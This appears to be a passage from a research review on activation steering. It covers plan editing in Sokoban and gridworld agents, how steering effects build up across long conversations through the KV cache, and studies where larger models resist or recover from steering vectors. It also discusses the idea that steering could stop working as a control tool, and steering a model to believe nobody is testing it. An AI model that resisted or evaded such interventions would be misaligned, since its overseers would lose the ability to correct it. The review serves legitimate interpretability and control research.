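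Bush and colleagues also varied how many squares of the long route they edited, from none to three. Editing more squares helped at low doses but hurt at high doses, probably because several strong edits together pushed the activations outside the range the network had learned to handle. Leaving out the "never" edits on the short route also lowered the success rate, especially for the agent's own path. These results suggest that on larger boards, where routes are longer, an experimenter would have to edit more squares and use a lower dose at each. This is an extrapolation, because all the boards tested were the same size.

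A test without any edits does show that distance affects planning. In each level, the agent started beside a box that it could push onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, but doing so would cut it off from another box at the far end. The network seems to detect this problem by extending its plan backward from the far end, square by square, which takes longer in a longer corridor. Researchers can give it more time by holding the agent still for a few steps at the start while the network keeps computing. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no such steps for a corridor of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

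Editing the plan could replace this extra time. Bush and colleagues took 200 similar levels, none of which the agent solved without a pause, and wrote the right move into the activations at the mouth of the corridor. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. In the second layer, for example, editing where the agent planned to step worked well, while editing where it planned to push the box did no better than a random vector.

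### Harder levels

Levels designed for an experiment leave an agent with few alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained an agent of the same type and edited its plans on a standard set of hard levels. The playable area was again 8×8, so the environment was harder but no larger. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the agent's or the box's next move in the intended direction.

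Edits to the box's direction succeeded 49.3% of the time, and edits to the agent's direction succeeded 7.1% of the time. Some of the failures were reasonable, because the intended push would have trapped a box against a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the agent.

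Even these results required a more careful edit than the one Bush and colleagues had used. Adding a fixed vector was not enough on hard levels. Instead, the edit raised the probe's reading to a chosen level $r$,

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; r - h \cdot p),$$

where $h$ is the current state and $p$ is the probe's direction. If the reading $h \cdot p$ is already above $r$, nothing changes, and otherwise the edit adds exactly what is missing. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. A fixed dose that was good enough for simple levels thus failed on complex ones, and a dose that depended on the state recovered much of the effect, at least for boxes.

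When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed that. They suggest this happened because they had edited only the activations for the current square, and those for the rest of the board still conflicted with the edit. A larger board would leave even more of the old plan in place.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked inside the same network again and found that they did not need probes to read the plan. Individual channels already held it. A high value at some square in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different plans for one square when two boxes have to cross it at different times. Editing these channels worked better than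 using the probes:

| Target of the edit | Probe vectors, handcrafted levels | Probe vectors, hard levels | Plan channels, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 90–99% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Box's path | 56–81% | 82.5% | 86.3% |

The handcrafted column counts whole levels solved by the intended route, while the other two count single moves, so comparing it with them means little. The comparison between probes and channels is fairer. For the agent's path, the success rate more than doubled from probes to channels, although some of the gain may be due to easier levels. The remaining failures don't necessarily show weak control, because the channels for the agent's path only matter when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Much of the apparent loss of control on hard levels therefore came from imprecise edits and a strict test.

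Editing the channels that hold only the next move succeeded 98.9% to 99.7% of the time. These edits control one step almost perfectly, but they do not show that the agent has adopted a different plan.

### Larger boards

The original Sokoban network cannot play on a board larger than 10×10, because its last layers expect a fixed number of inputs. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from every square and combined the readings. They then ran the modified agent on a public collection of levels:

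| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Larger levels in such a collection are likely to have more boxes and harder puzzles, so size is not the only difference. Zig-zag corridors make a cleaner test because they are simple and differ only in length. The agent solved every corridor up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 onward, no matter how much extra time it had to plan.

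These tests measured the agent's ability, and nobody tried to redirect it. But the 2025 paper suggests a reason long routes fail that also matters for control. The network builds a plan by passing activation from each square of a route to the next, and the weights that do this are too weak to keep a very long route stable. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

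That is a single level, and the edit made the agent more capable without changing what it was trying to do. But a plan that an experimenter writes into the network has to spread through the same weights, so on a large board it would presumably fade in the same way, even if the edit were perfect. An experimenter might have to strengthen these weights before trying to retarget the agent, and someone who didn't know about them could easily conclude that retargeting doesn't work on large boards.

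### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids of different sizes. They wrote each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the agent, and asked the model for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and from fully open to maze-like. They used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

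The model always saw the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding squares until the agent came near them, but GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends and needlessly retraced its steps. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had some of these problems, so the researchers left hidden grids for later work. The full view limits what the study implies for ordinary agents, which often have to find out where things are as they go. The invoice agent from earlier sections, for example, cannot see the contents of ten thousand files at once. The maze and Sokoban agents also saw their whole environment at every step.

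Without any steering, the share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest:

| Grid size | Optimal moves | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 60.1% |

Wall density had an even larger effect, with accuracy falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. After the researchers allowed for size and density, distance to the goal mattered only on the larger grids. Any test of steering on these grids would have to allow for these effects.

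The model also had something like the maze network's competing goal. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in grids that had no door, and the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A larger environment usually contains more objects, and some of them may attract the agent in ways nobody intended.

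The last column of the table comes from probes, small nonlinear networks that Arghal and colleagues trained to predict what was on each grid square from one layer's activations. They were right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. If the map is not encoded along fixed directions, adding a steering vector may be a poor way to move the goal, even though a nonlinear probe can find it.

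As the grids grew, the probe picked the exact squares of the agent and the goal less often, but its average error stayed below two squares, even at 15×15. Part of the decline in exact matches is expected, because a 15×15 grid has 225 squares and a 7×7 grid has 49. An error of two squares is smaller relative to a larger grid, but in a dense maze it can still put the goal on the wrong side of a wall.

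An inaccurate internal map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Averaged over all conditions, 57.9% of its bad moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. But the model's moves fit the true grid better than they fit the decoded map (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over sizes), so the probe must have missed some of the model's information about the grid.

Another experiment used probes to read the model's plan from its activations. The best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time, using activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move. The best result for the next five moves together was 7.3%, using activations recorded before the reasoning, so the drop between the two figures is hard to interpret. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next move 41.5% of the time. If it had done equally well on each of five moves, and independently,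 it would have got all five right 1.2% of the time, about a sixth of its actual score. Most of the drop therefore comes from errors compounding across moves, and it doesn't mean that later moves are harder to read than the first. The test also pooled grids of all sizes, so it measures the effect of a longer plan, not of a larger environment.

Arghal and colleagues tried to control the model by activation patching. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the best move in one was a bad move in the other, and copied activations between them. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move. Patching all layers at once did change it, provided they patched the text of the grid or the last position before the answer. When both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so its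 effect was not simply to disrupt the model.

Patching the text of the grid in every layer is close to showing the model the other grid. Similarly, in the maze, moving the real cheese worked better than any edit inside the network. Patching single layers failed, which suggests that the model carries the information redundantly, as the maze network did in its 11 channels and in other circuits that researchers did not identify.

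All the patching was done on 7×7 grids, however, so the study shows that a model's map becomes less exact as the environment grows, but not that control weakens. Repeating the all-layer patch on 15×15 grids would probably reveal little, since it should work wherever the model can find its own way. Patching a few layers at a time would be more useful, because it could show whether larger grids require patching more layers.

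## Making the conversation longer: steering over many turns

The maze network receives a new image of the maze at every step, but a chat model's input includes the whole conversation so far. Over 20 turns of a few hundred tokens each, a steering vector changes the model's state thousands of times. Those changes can affect later replies because the software stores and reuses some of the altered activations, and because the text that steering helped produce becomes part of the model's input.

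### What the key-value cache stores

Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each layer, the model turns every token's state into three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes an average of their values in which better matches count for more. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write this in a form equivalent to

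$$o = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q$ is the current token's query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache. This saves the model from processing the entire text again for each new token, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) explains.

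Now suppose an experimenter adds a vector after layer 20 of a 36-layer model, at every token the model generates.

1. The first token's state after layer 20 contains the vector. Layers 21 to 36 compute their keys and values from altered states, and the software stores them. The entries for the first 20 layers are clean.
2. At the second token, the experimenter adds the vector again. In layer 21, attention also reads the first token's altered value, so the second token picks up its own shift and part of the first token's.
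3. Layer 22 computes the second token's key and value from that doubly altered state, and the software stores those too.
4. When the user writes another message, the model reads all these entries while processing it, even if the experimenter steers only the replies.

### Why the effect can build up

Attention averages the values of tokens, so the effect of altered tokens does not grow in proportion to their number. If every altered value is off by 1 and a quarter of the attention goes to altered tokens, the result is off by 0.25. It can never be off by more than 1, however long the conversation gets. But the share of attention that goes to altered tokens can rise, because the first reply follows only an unsteered prompt, while the twentieth also follows 19 steered replies.

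Each layer also passes its shift on to the next. Suppose every layer adds a tenth of the average shift across the tokens it attends to. Over the 16 layers above the edit, an initial shift of 1 grows to about 1.5 if a quarter of the attention goes to altered tokens, and to about 3.2 if three quarters does. These numbers are invented, and real layers may cancel part of the shift, but the example illustrates how a steering strength that works for the first reply could be too strong for the twentieth.

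The altered keys and queries matter as well as the altered values. *Don't Lose Focus* argues that steering changes which tokens' queries and keys match, drawing attention away from the tokens the model needs.

Belitsky and colleagues also argue that repeated edits compound, but they offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. Their method edits the stored keys and values of one prompt token, only once. On a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary activation steering resulted in 74.2%. Their method slightly lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

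A stored edit, then, isn't harmful in itself and can even steer the model. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, changing the state of one existing token gives an attention head exactly the output it would have had with an extra prompt token. In their tests on four models and five tasks, steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the control of steering every token, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Steering that one token could also affect the format of a final answer that followed a stretch of unsteered reasoning.

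### Reading its own steered text

Some of that lasting influence may come through the text of earlier replies. If a steered reply mentions islands often, the next reply is more likely to mention them too, even if the software discards the cache and recomputes it without steering. Bad text can lead to more bad text in the same way. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had a model write a long narrative in the style of Joseph Conrad by repeatedly continuing its own output. The story drifted under every method, with or without steering, but incoherence rose most when steering was applied at a fixed strength.

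The two routes need different remedies. Recomputing the cache between turns would remove the stored shifts, though it takes extra computation, but it would leave any garbled replies already in the conversation. An experimenter has to hold one route fixed to tell the two apart.

Vitenko (2026) did this in *VERS*, a method that shortens a model's reasoning by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, where the model often starts to doubt its work. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers, about 1.9 million tokens, through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Steering changed the probability of the token right after a steered break by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of them the ratio of the probabilities with and without steering was between 0.8 and 1.2.

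In an earlier test, steering also kept its effect on doubt, removing at least 99% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt at every stage of an answer, up to the 50th paragraph. But in the cache test, only about 1% of tokens came right after a steered break, so altered tokens made up a tiny share of the context. Repeating the test with a vector added at every token over many turns would show how much of the damage in long conversations comes from the cache.

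### System prompts fade

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, has almost the opposite weakness over many turns, because it becomes a smaller share of the text. Suppose the instruction takes up 50 tokens and each turn adds 300. If the model paid equal attention to every token, the instruction would get 14% of the attention after one turn and 0.8% after twenty, though real attention is far from equal. A steering vector avoids this dilution because the experimenter adds it at full strength to every new token.

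*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) recounts work from 2024 in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers suggested this kind of dilution as a cause. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) adds that earlier errors and distractions in the conversation interfere with later replies, which is the text route again. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as fluctuating around a stable level, so the decline could level off and leave an instruction with part of its force.

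*ContextEcho* (2026) found that many newer models still drift from their usual assistant persona when given records of long coding sessions. The amount of drift varied greatly across the 23 frontier models tested, and one barely changed.

### The 20-turn comparison

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared steering methods against a system prompt over 20 turns (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*). They steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, and held 30 conversations with each method. After an opening request, every conversation used the same series of follow-up questions, with replies of up to 300 tokens. A second language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

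The table shows the share of replies that passed, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. Contrastive activation addition is the standard method of averaging differences between pairs of examples. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each activation so that its typical range matches that of the target concept.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
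| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive activation addition and the system prompt failed in opposite ways, although the last column makes them look like a severe and a mild case of the same problem. With contrastive activation addition, the concept appeared as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but the text around it became repetitive. The system prompt kept the text fluent, but the concept gradually disappeared. Increasing the steering strength would therefore be the wrong response to the first problem, while repeating the instruction might well help with the second.

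Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for every steering method on the first turn. Most people would tune a vector this way, so the test is realistic, but it does not show that contrastive activation addition fails over 20 turns at every dose. At the chosen dose, about a third of its early replies were already not fluent. At a lower dose, replies might have expressed the concept less often at first, but the steering might have lasted longer.

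### Removing what the vector should not contain

The new method tries to remove accidental content from the vector before anyone uses it. In the two-number example from the first section, the steering vector (2, 1) included an accidental shift in format. Suppose the experimenter also has examples of angry, sad and fearful text, and their format varies just as much. Then format is probably not part of what makes text cheerful, so the method drops it, leaving (2, 0).

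With real activations, Xenos and colleagues compute

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|}\sum_{c \in N_t} S_c, \qquad v_t = W W^{\top}(\mu_t - \mu_G).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average activation for the target concept, and $\mu_G$ is the mean of these averages over all concepts. Each matrix $S_c$ measures how far the examples of concept $c$ lie from $\mu_G$ in every direction, $N_t$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets their weight. The columns of $W$ are the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target's examples stand out most from those of the other concepts. Multiplying by $W W^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference along those directions.

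The test used vectors built from lopsided data, in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Without the filter, the vector pointed largely toward those topics, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. With the filter, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

A cleaner vector should last longer, because anything in it besides the concept also enters the cache at every token. The 20-turn result fits this account but doesn't establish it. Xenos and colleagues attribute the other methods' decline to "persistent KV caching", but they did not separate the effect of the cache from that of the text. The new method also started with 98% of its replies fluent, so it could lose much more fluency than contrastive activation addition before the damage became serious. It lost 15 points of fluency, while the system prompt lost none. Its nine-point lead over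 the prompt at the end is based on about 90 replies for each, too few to rule out chance.

### Steering through attention

Another remedy changes where the edit enters the model rather than the vector's content. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering, or GCAD, in *Prompt-Activation Duality*. According to *Improving Activation Steering*, an author's page about that paper, ordinary steering makes a large change to the residual stream after attention and the rest of the layer have run. GCAD starts from a system prompt that produces the desired behavior and extracts what that prompt contributes to the output of attention. It then adds this smaller contribution at the same point, with a gate that controls whether it is applied at each token.

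The altered states still go into the cache. But there should be less to accumulate, because each edit is smaller and the gate can leave some tokens alone. The edits also resemble something the model already handles well, since later layers routinely process the contributions of system prompts. (*Steer Like the LLM* follows a similar idea, training its interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt with a different dose at each position.)

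On persona tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average coherence drift improved from −18.6 with standard steering to −1.9 with GCAD, and trait expression at turn 10 rose from 78.0% to 93.1%. A system prompt alone stayed stable under the same conditions, so conversation length alone cannot have caused the breakdown under standard steering. The page attributes the breakdown to contamination of the cache. However, the steered model may also have gotten worse by reading its own less coherent replies. The comparison with a prompt doesn't rule this out, because the prompted model's earlier replies were fluent.

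Choosing which tokens to steer may matter as much as moving the intervention to attention. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama-3.3-70B talked for ten turns with a simulated user in distress, under a system prompt that told it to be dismissive. Steering every token toward compassion restored compassion, but coherence declined over the conversation. Two selective methods edited the same residual stream only at tokens whose state fell on the dismissive side of a boundary, and they restored compassion without this decline. All three methods used settings chosen on single replies, so such settings can still work over ten turns.

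### When the conversation pulls the other way

A fixed list of follow-up questions leaves out users' own aims. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward one of two competing values, such as security or self-direction, while a simulated user argued for the same value or its opposite. After each of ten turns, they ran the conversation through the model again without steering and read its values with a probe, so the scores reflect the text rather than the steering vector's direct effect on the activations.

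The effect of system prompts faded here as well. When Qwen3-14B was instructed to favor self-direction and the user favored security, it scored 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama-3.1-8B drifted even when the user supported the value it was instructed to favor. It was told to favor power over universalism, but it was back to favoring universalism by turn 7. The text stayed fluent in both cases, so someone reading only for quality would not have noticed the change.

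Contrastive activation addition held its direction better, but when steered in some directions, the model fell into loops. When the steering and the user both pushed Llama-3.1-8B toward universalism, its average coherence was 24.5 out of 100, compared with 84.8 when both pushed toward power and 93.0 with no steering. A version with an adaptive dose delayed these collapses but did not prevent them.

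These collapses are weak evidence that the effects of steering build up slowly. If the first reply had been as coherent as an unsteered one, the other nine would have had to average about 17 to bring the mean down to 24.5. The model must have broken down almost immediately, so the dose or the direction is a more likely cause than the length of the conversation.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting late in a conversation. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the target style partway through conversations of up to 24 turns. In the longest ones, contrastive activation addition moved Qwen3-30B-A3B toward the new style more than a prompt did (0.497 against 0.344 on their scale), with almost the same reply quality. The result was similar for Llama-3.1-8B. This experiment measures how well a new instruction takes effect in a long context, not how long an old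 one lasts, but it does test a case where the prompt has to compete with everything already in the conversation and the steering vector doesn't.

### From style to goals

Most of these tests measure style, persona or the topic of a reply, and none requires the model to pursue a goal from one turn to the next. Xenos and colleagues stopped scoring whether replies were relevant to the request after the first turn, because the later questions made sense only in context. In later turns, a fluent reply about islands would therefore pass even if it ignored the user's question. The test has a target score and a measure of text quality, but no task success rate.

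The honesty test in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* comes closest to involving a goal. A system prompt told the model to hide several details of a past failure, and a simulated user asked about one detail per turn for five turns. All three steering methods restored honesty and kept the text coherent, although steering every token produced the most repetition. But the model could answer each question without having done anything useful in earlier turns.

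When a conversation has a goal, its turns depend on each other. If steering pulls attention away from the message in which a user set a budget, the model can keep a cheerful tone while planning a trip that exceeds it. A better test would spread one such task over 20 turns, without tools, and score both the tone and the finished plan for the steered and unsteered models.

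## Using a more capable model: recovery from steering

People usually give their longest tasks to their most capable models, so a steering method that worked on a small model in short tests may have to control a much stronger one. Some researchers expect steering to fail as models improve, partly because a model can return to its task mid-reply while the steering vector is still applied.

### Starting over in mid-reply

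McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward unrelated topics. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it toward body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the explanation still contained a stray reference to optics.

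For each vector, the researchers chose a steering strength that lowered the average first-attempt score to about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 for unsteered replies. A second model split each reply into attempts, counting a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, and scored each one. A reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

Llama-3.3-70B, the most resistant model, explicitly recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 replies. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. Recovery was rare even under a generous definition, by which a rise from 10 to 20 points would count. Steering clearly caused the recoveries, because no model started over in any of 7,892 unsteered replies.

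| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Started over | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 linked features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing replies paired with their own questions and replies paired with the wrong ones. They picked 26 features whose activity differed. Removing all 26 cut new starts by 25% and recoveries by 27%, which amounts to about one reply in a hundred. Most recoveries still happened, so these features are at most part of the mechanism. About half of the features were no more active on irrelevant text than on relevant text, so they are not simply detectors of irrelevance. A repeat on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because removing the features only reduced recoveries from about 12 to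 about 9 in some 240 replies.

The prompt had a much larger effect. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic roughly quadrupled both rates. About half of the new starts led to an improvement, with or without the prompt, so the prompt made the model try more often but not more successfully. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had the same result.

An agent's instructions may well contain a similar sentence, and a long task gives it many chances to work. If every reply had an independent 3.8% chance of recovery, 54% of 20-reply runs would contain at least one recovery, and a 14.8% chance would raise that to 96%.

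### What sets off a recovery

A steered model may start over because it detects the vector in its activations, or only because it is responding to the irrelevant text it has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the opening of an irrelevant reply and let it continue. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those new attempts were improvements. With steering on, the model started over in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those attempts were improvements. Irrelevant text is therefore enough to trigger a new attempt, and steering makes new attempts rarer and less likely to be improvements. Models can sometimes report that something has altered their activations, which *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested in Qwen and Llama models, but recovery doesn't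 seem to require this ability.

It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterward. For 447 recoveries, the researchers scored three kinds of text the model wrote with the vector on. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7, text that followed a relevant unsteered passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. They conclude that relevant text in the context explains about half of the improvement and that something else explains the rest. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because a reply entered the set only if its second attempt had improved. The model's own text had therefore been selected for quality, while the other two kinds had not.

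The vectors in this study also clearly conflicted with the question. The researchers left out abstract features because models have trouble recognizing abstract steering as abnormal. A vector for honesty, or for asking before renaming a file, is abstract and usually compatible with the task, so it may lead to far fewer recoveries. In the compassion test from the previous section, the same Llama-3.3-70B stayed compassionate for ten turns under steering, despite a system prompt instructing it to be dismissive.

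The study also doesn't show that size causes recovery. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, and the other models 48% to 62% of the way through. An earlier edit leaves more layers to compensate for it, and the researchers chose Llama's layer partly because it produced clearer recoveries. Their scoring also missed responses that got back on topic unannounced. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, describes the link between size and recovery as preliminary in its summary, *Endogenous Steering Resistance*.

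### Could the range of usable doses close?

A 2026 blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, makes a more general argument about recovery. A dose has to be strong enough to prevent the model from recovering but weak enough to leave it competent. In the two-number example from the first section, doses between 1.5 and 3 worked. If the lower limit rises or the upper limit falls as models improve, the two limits eventually meet and no dose works.

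Results from Llama-3.3-70B show why experimenters can't just raise the dose to prevent recovery. In a separate test, the model recovered most often at doses slightly below the usual one. It recovered less often at high doses, but only because its text broke down into repetition.

For the post, Claude ran an experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trying to make them say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. At each steering strength, Claude measured how often the replies contained the word "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python problems. The usable range of strengths shrank as the models grew, and the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

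The experiment measures competence coarsely, with only five problems, and uses a crude vector made from a single pair of words. It also doesn't show recovery. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which makes them harder for a simple vector to override. If so, it might be hard to give a large model a false belief but still easy to change its tone or habits. The author chose false facts because one proposed use of steering is to make a model believe that nobody is testing it, but concedes that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague suspicion of being in a test.

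Several readers blamed the method. One compared it to fourteenth-century surgery and suggested that larger models may represent concepts along more complicated shapes, so that adding a fixed vector pushes the activations outside the range the model can handle. Another had steered Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters using a different method, which works through the structure of the weights, and saw no clear limit. A comparison of steering methods by Yang and colleagues gives some independent support to the idea that better methods widen the range in which steering works. Methods that learn their intervention through training generally had fewer side effects for a given effect than those that don't. However, the comparison covered only two models, so it doesn't show whether this advantage grows with model size.

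The author accepted that better methods might help, but replied that safety would then depend on finding a new method each time models improved. This objection is stronger than the forecast in the post's title. The word "soon" is based on an analogy with test awareness, which became a serious problem for evaluators about a year and a half after its first signs. Resistance to steering need not grow at that pace, and the newest model in which the post cites recovery is Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024.

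### Larger models in other experiments

The best-known evidence that size weakens steering comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 toward and away from refusing harmful requests, and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model,

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

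where $x$ is the size in billions of parameters. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline therefore happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. With three adjustable constants and only three models, a close fit is also no evidence that the curve has the right shape. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the vector, but they left stronger doses for later work.

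Doses are hard to compare across models, as Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show. They steered 17 models toward concepts such as Paris. With the same layer and raw dose in every Qwen3 model, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the same raw dose moved the residual stream by anything from 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. They therefore defined the dose as a fraction $c$ of that length,

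$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\, d,$$

where $d$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. They then picked the layer and the fraction for each model on one set of concepts and tested them on another.

Steering now worked at every size, up to 72 billion parameters. Across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, which is consistent with a moderate increase but only a slight decline. Wu and colleagues measured how much steering raised the probability of words related to the concept, but not whether the model could still do a task at that dose. Their result goes against the idea that larger models drown out a vector, but it doesn't rule out that the range of doses that steer a model without disrupting its work narrows as models grow.

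Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, came closer to measuring the range. They steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 toward four kinds of bad behavior, such as sycophancy and toxicity, using four methods for each. Their score combined the strength of the behavior with the coherence and variety of the text. The smaller model did better in 8 of the 16 combinations, the larger one in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. This fits the narrowing argument, although both models received the same ten doses of steering, which may have suited the smaller one better.

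Another recent study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), reports that newer, larger models are more steerable. Because the larger models were also newer, size may not explain the difference. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the study appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations.

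Among very small models, larger ones do seem easier to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of concepts that could be steered in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little gain after 2.8 billion. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model's choice of tool worked in every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters and was unreliable in smaller ones. A model probably has to represent a concept well before steering with a vector can work, and increasing the model's size after that helps less.

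A steering vector's target may matter more than the model's size. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward correct answers and raised its accuracy on three sets of questions, in one case from 78.1% to 80.0%. The gains are small, but this vector pushed in line with the model's knowledge, whereas the owl vector pushed against it.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and often goes back to revise them. This could give it more chances to correct a disturbance.

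Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but additional training on text from a reasoning model. They measured how often each model gave the tempting wrong answer to questions that lead people into well-known errors, such as ignoring how common something is. In three categories where both models were vulnerable, they steered along a direction that a linear probe had found in activations from before the reply began. In the Instruct model, the rate of tempting answers changed steadily with steering strength, from 31% at one extreme to 69% at the other, and the text stayed coherent. *CogBias* (2026) found a similarly steady response in other tests of biased judgment on Llama and Qwen. In the reasoning model, the rate varied by only 5 points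 and had no consistent relation to steering strength, although a probe could still read the bias from the model's activations.

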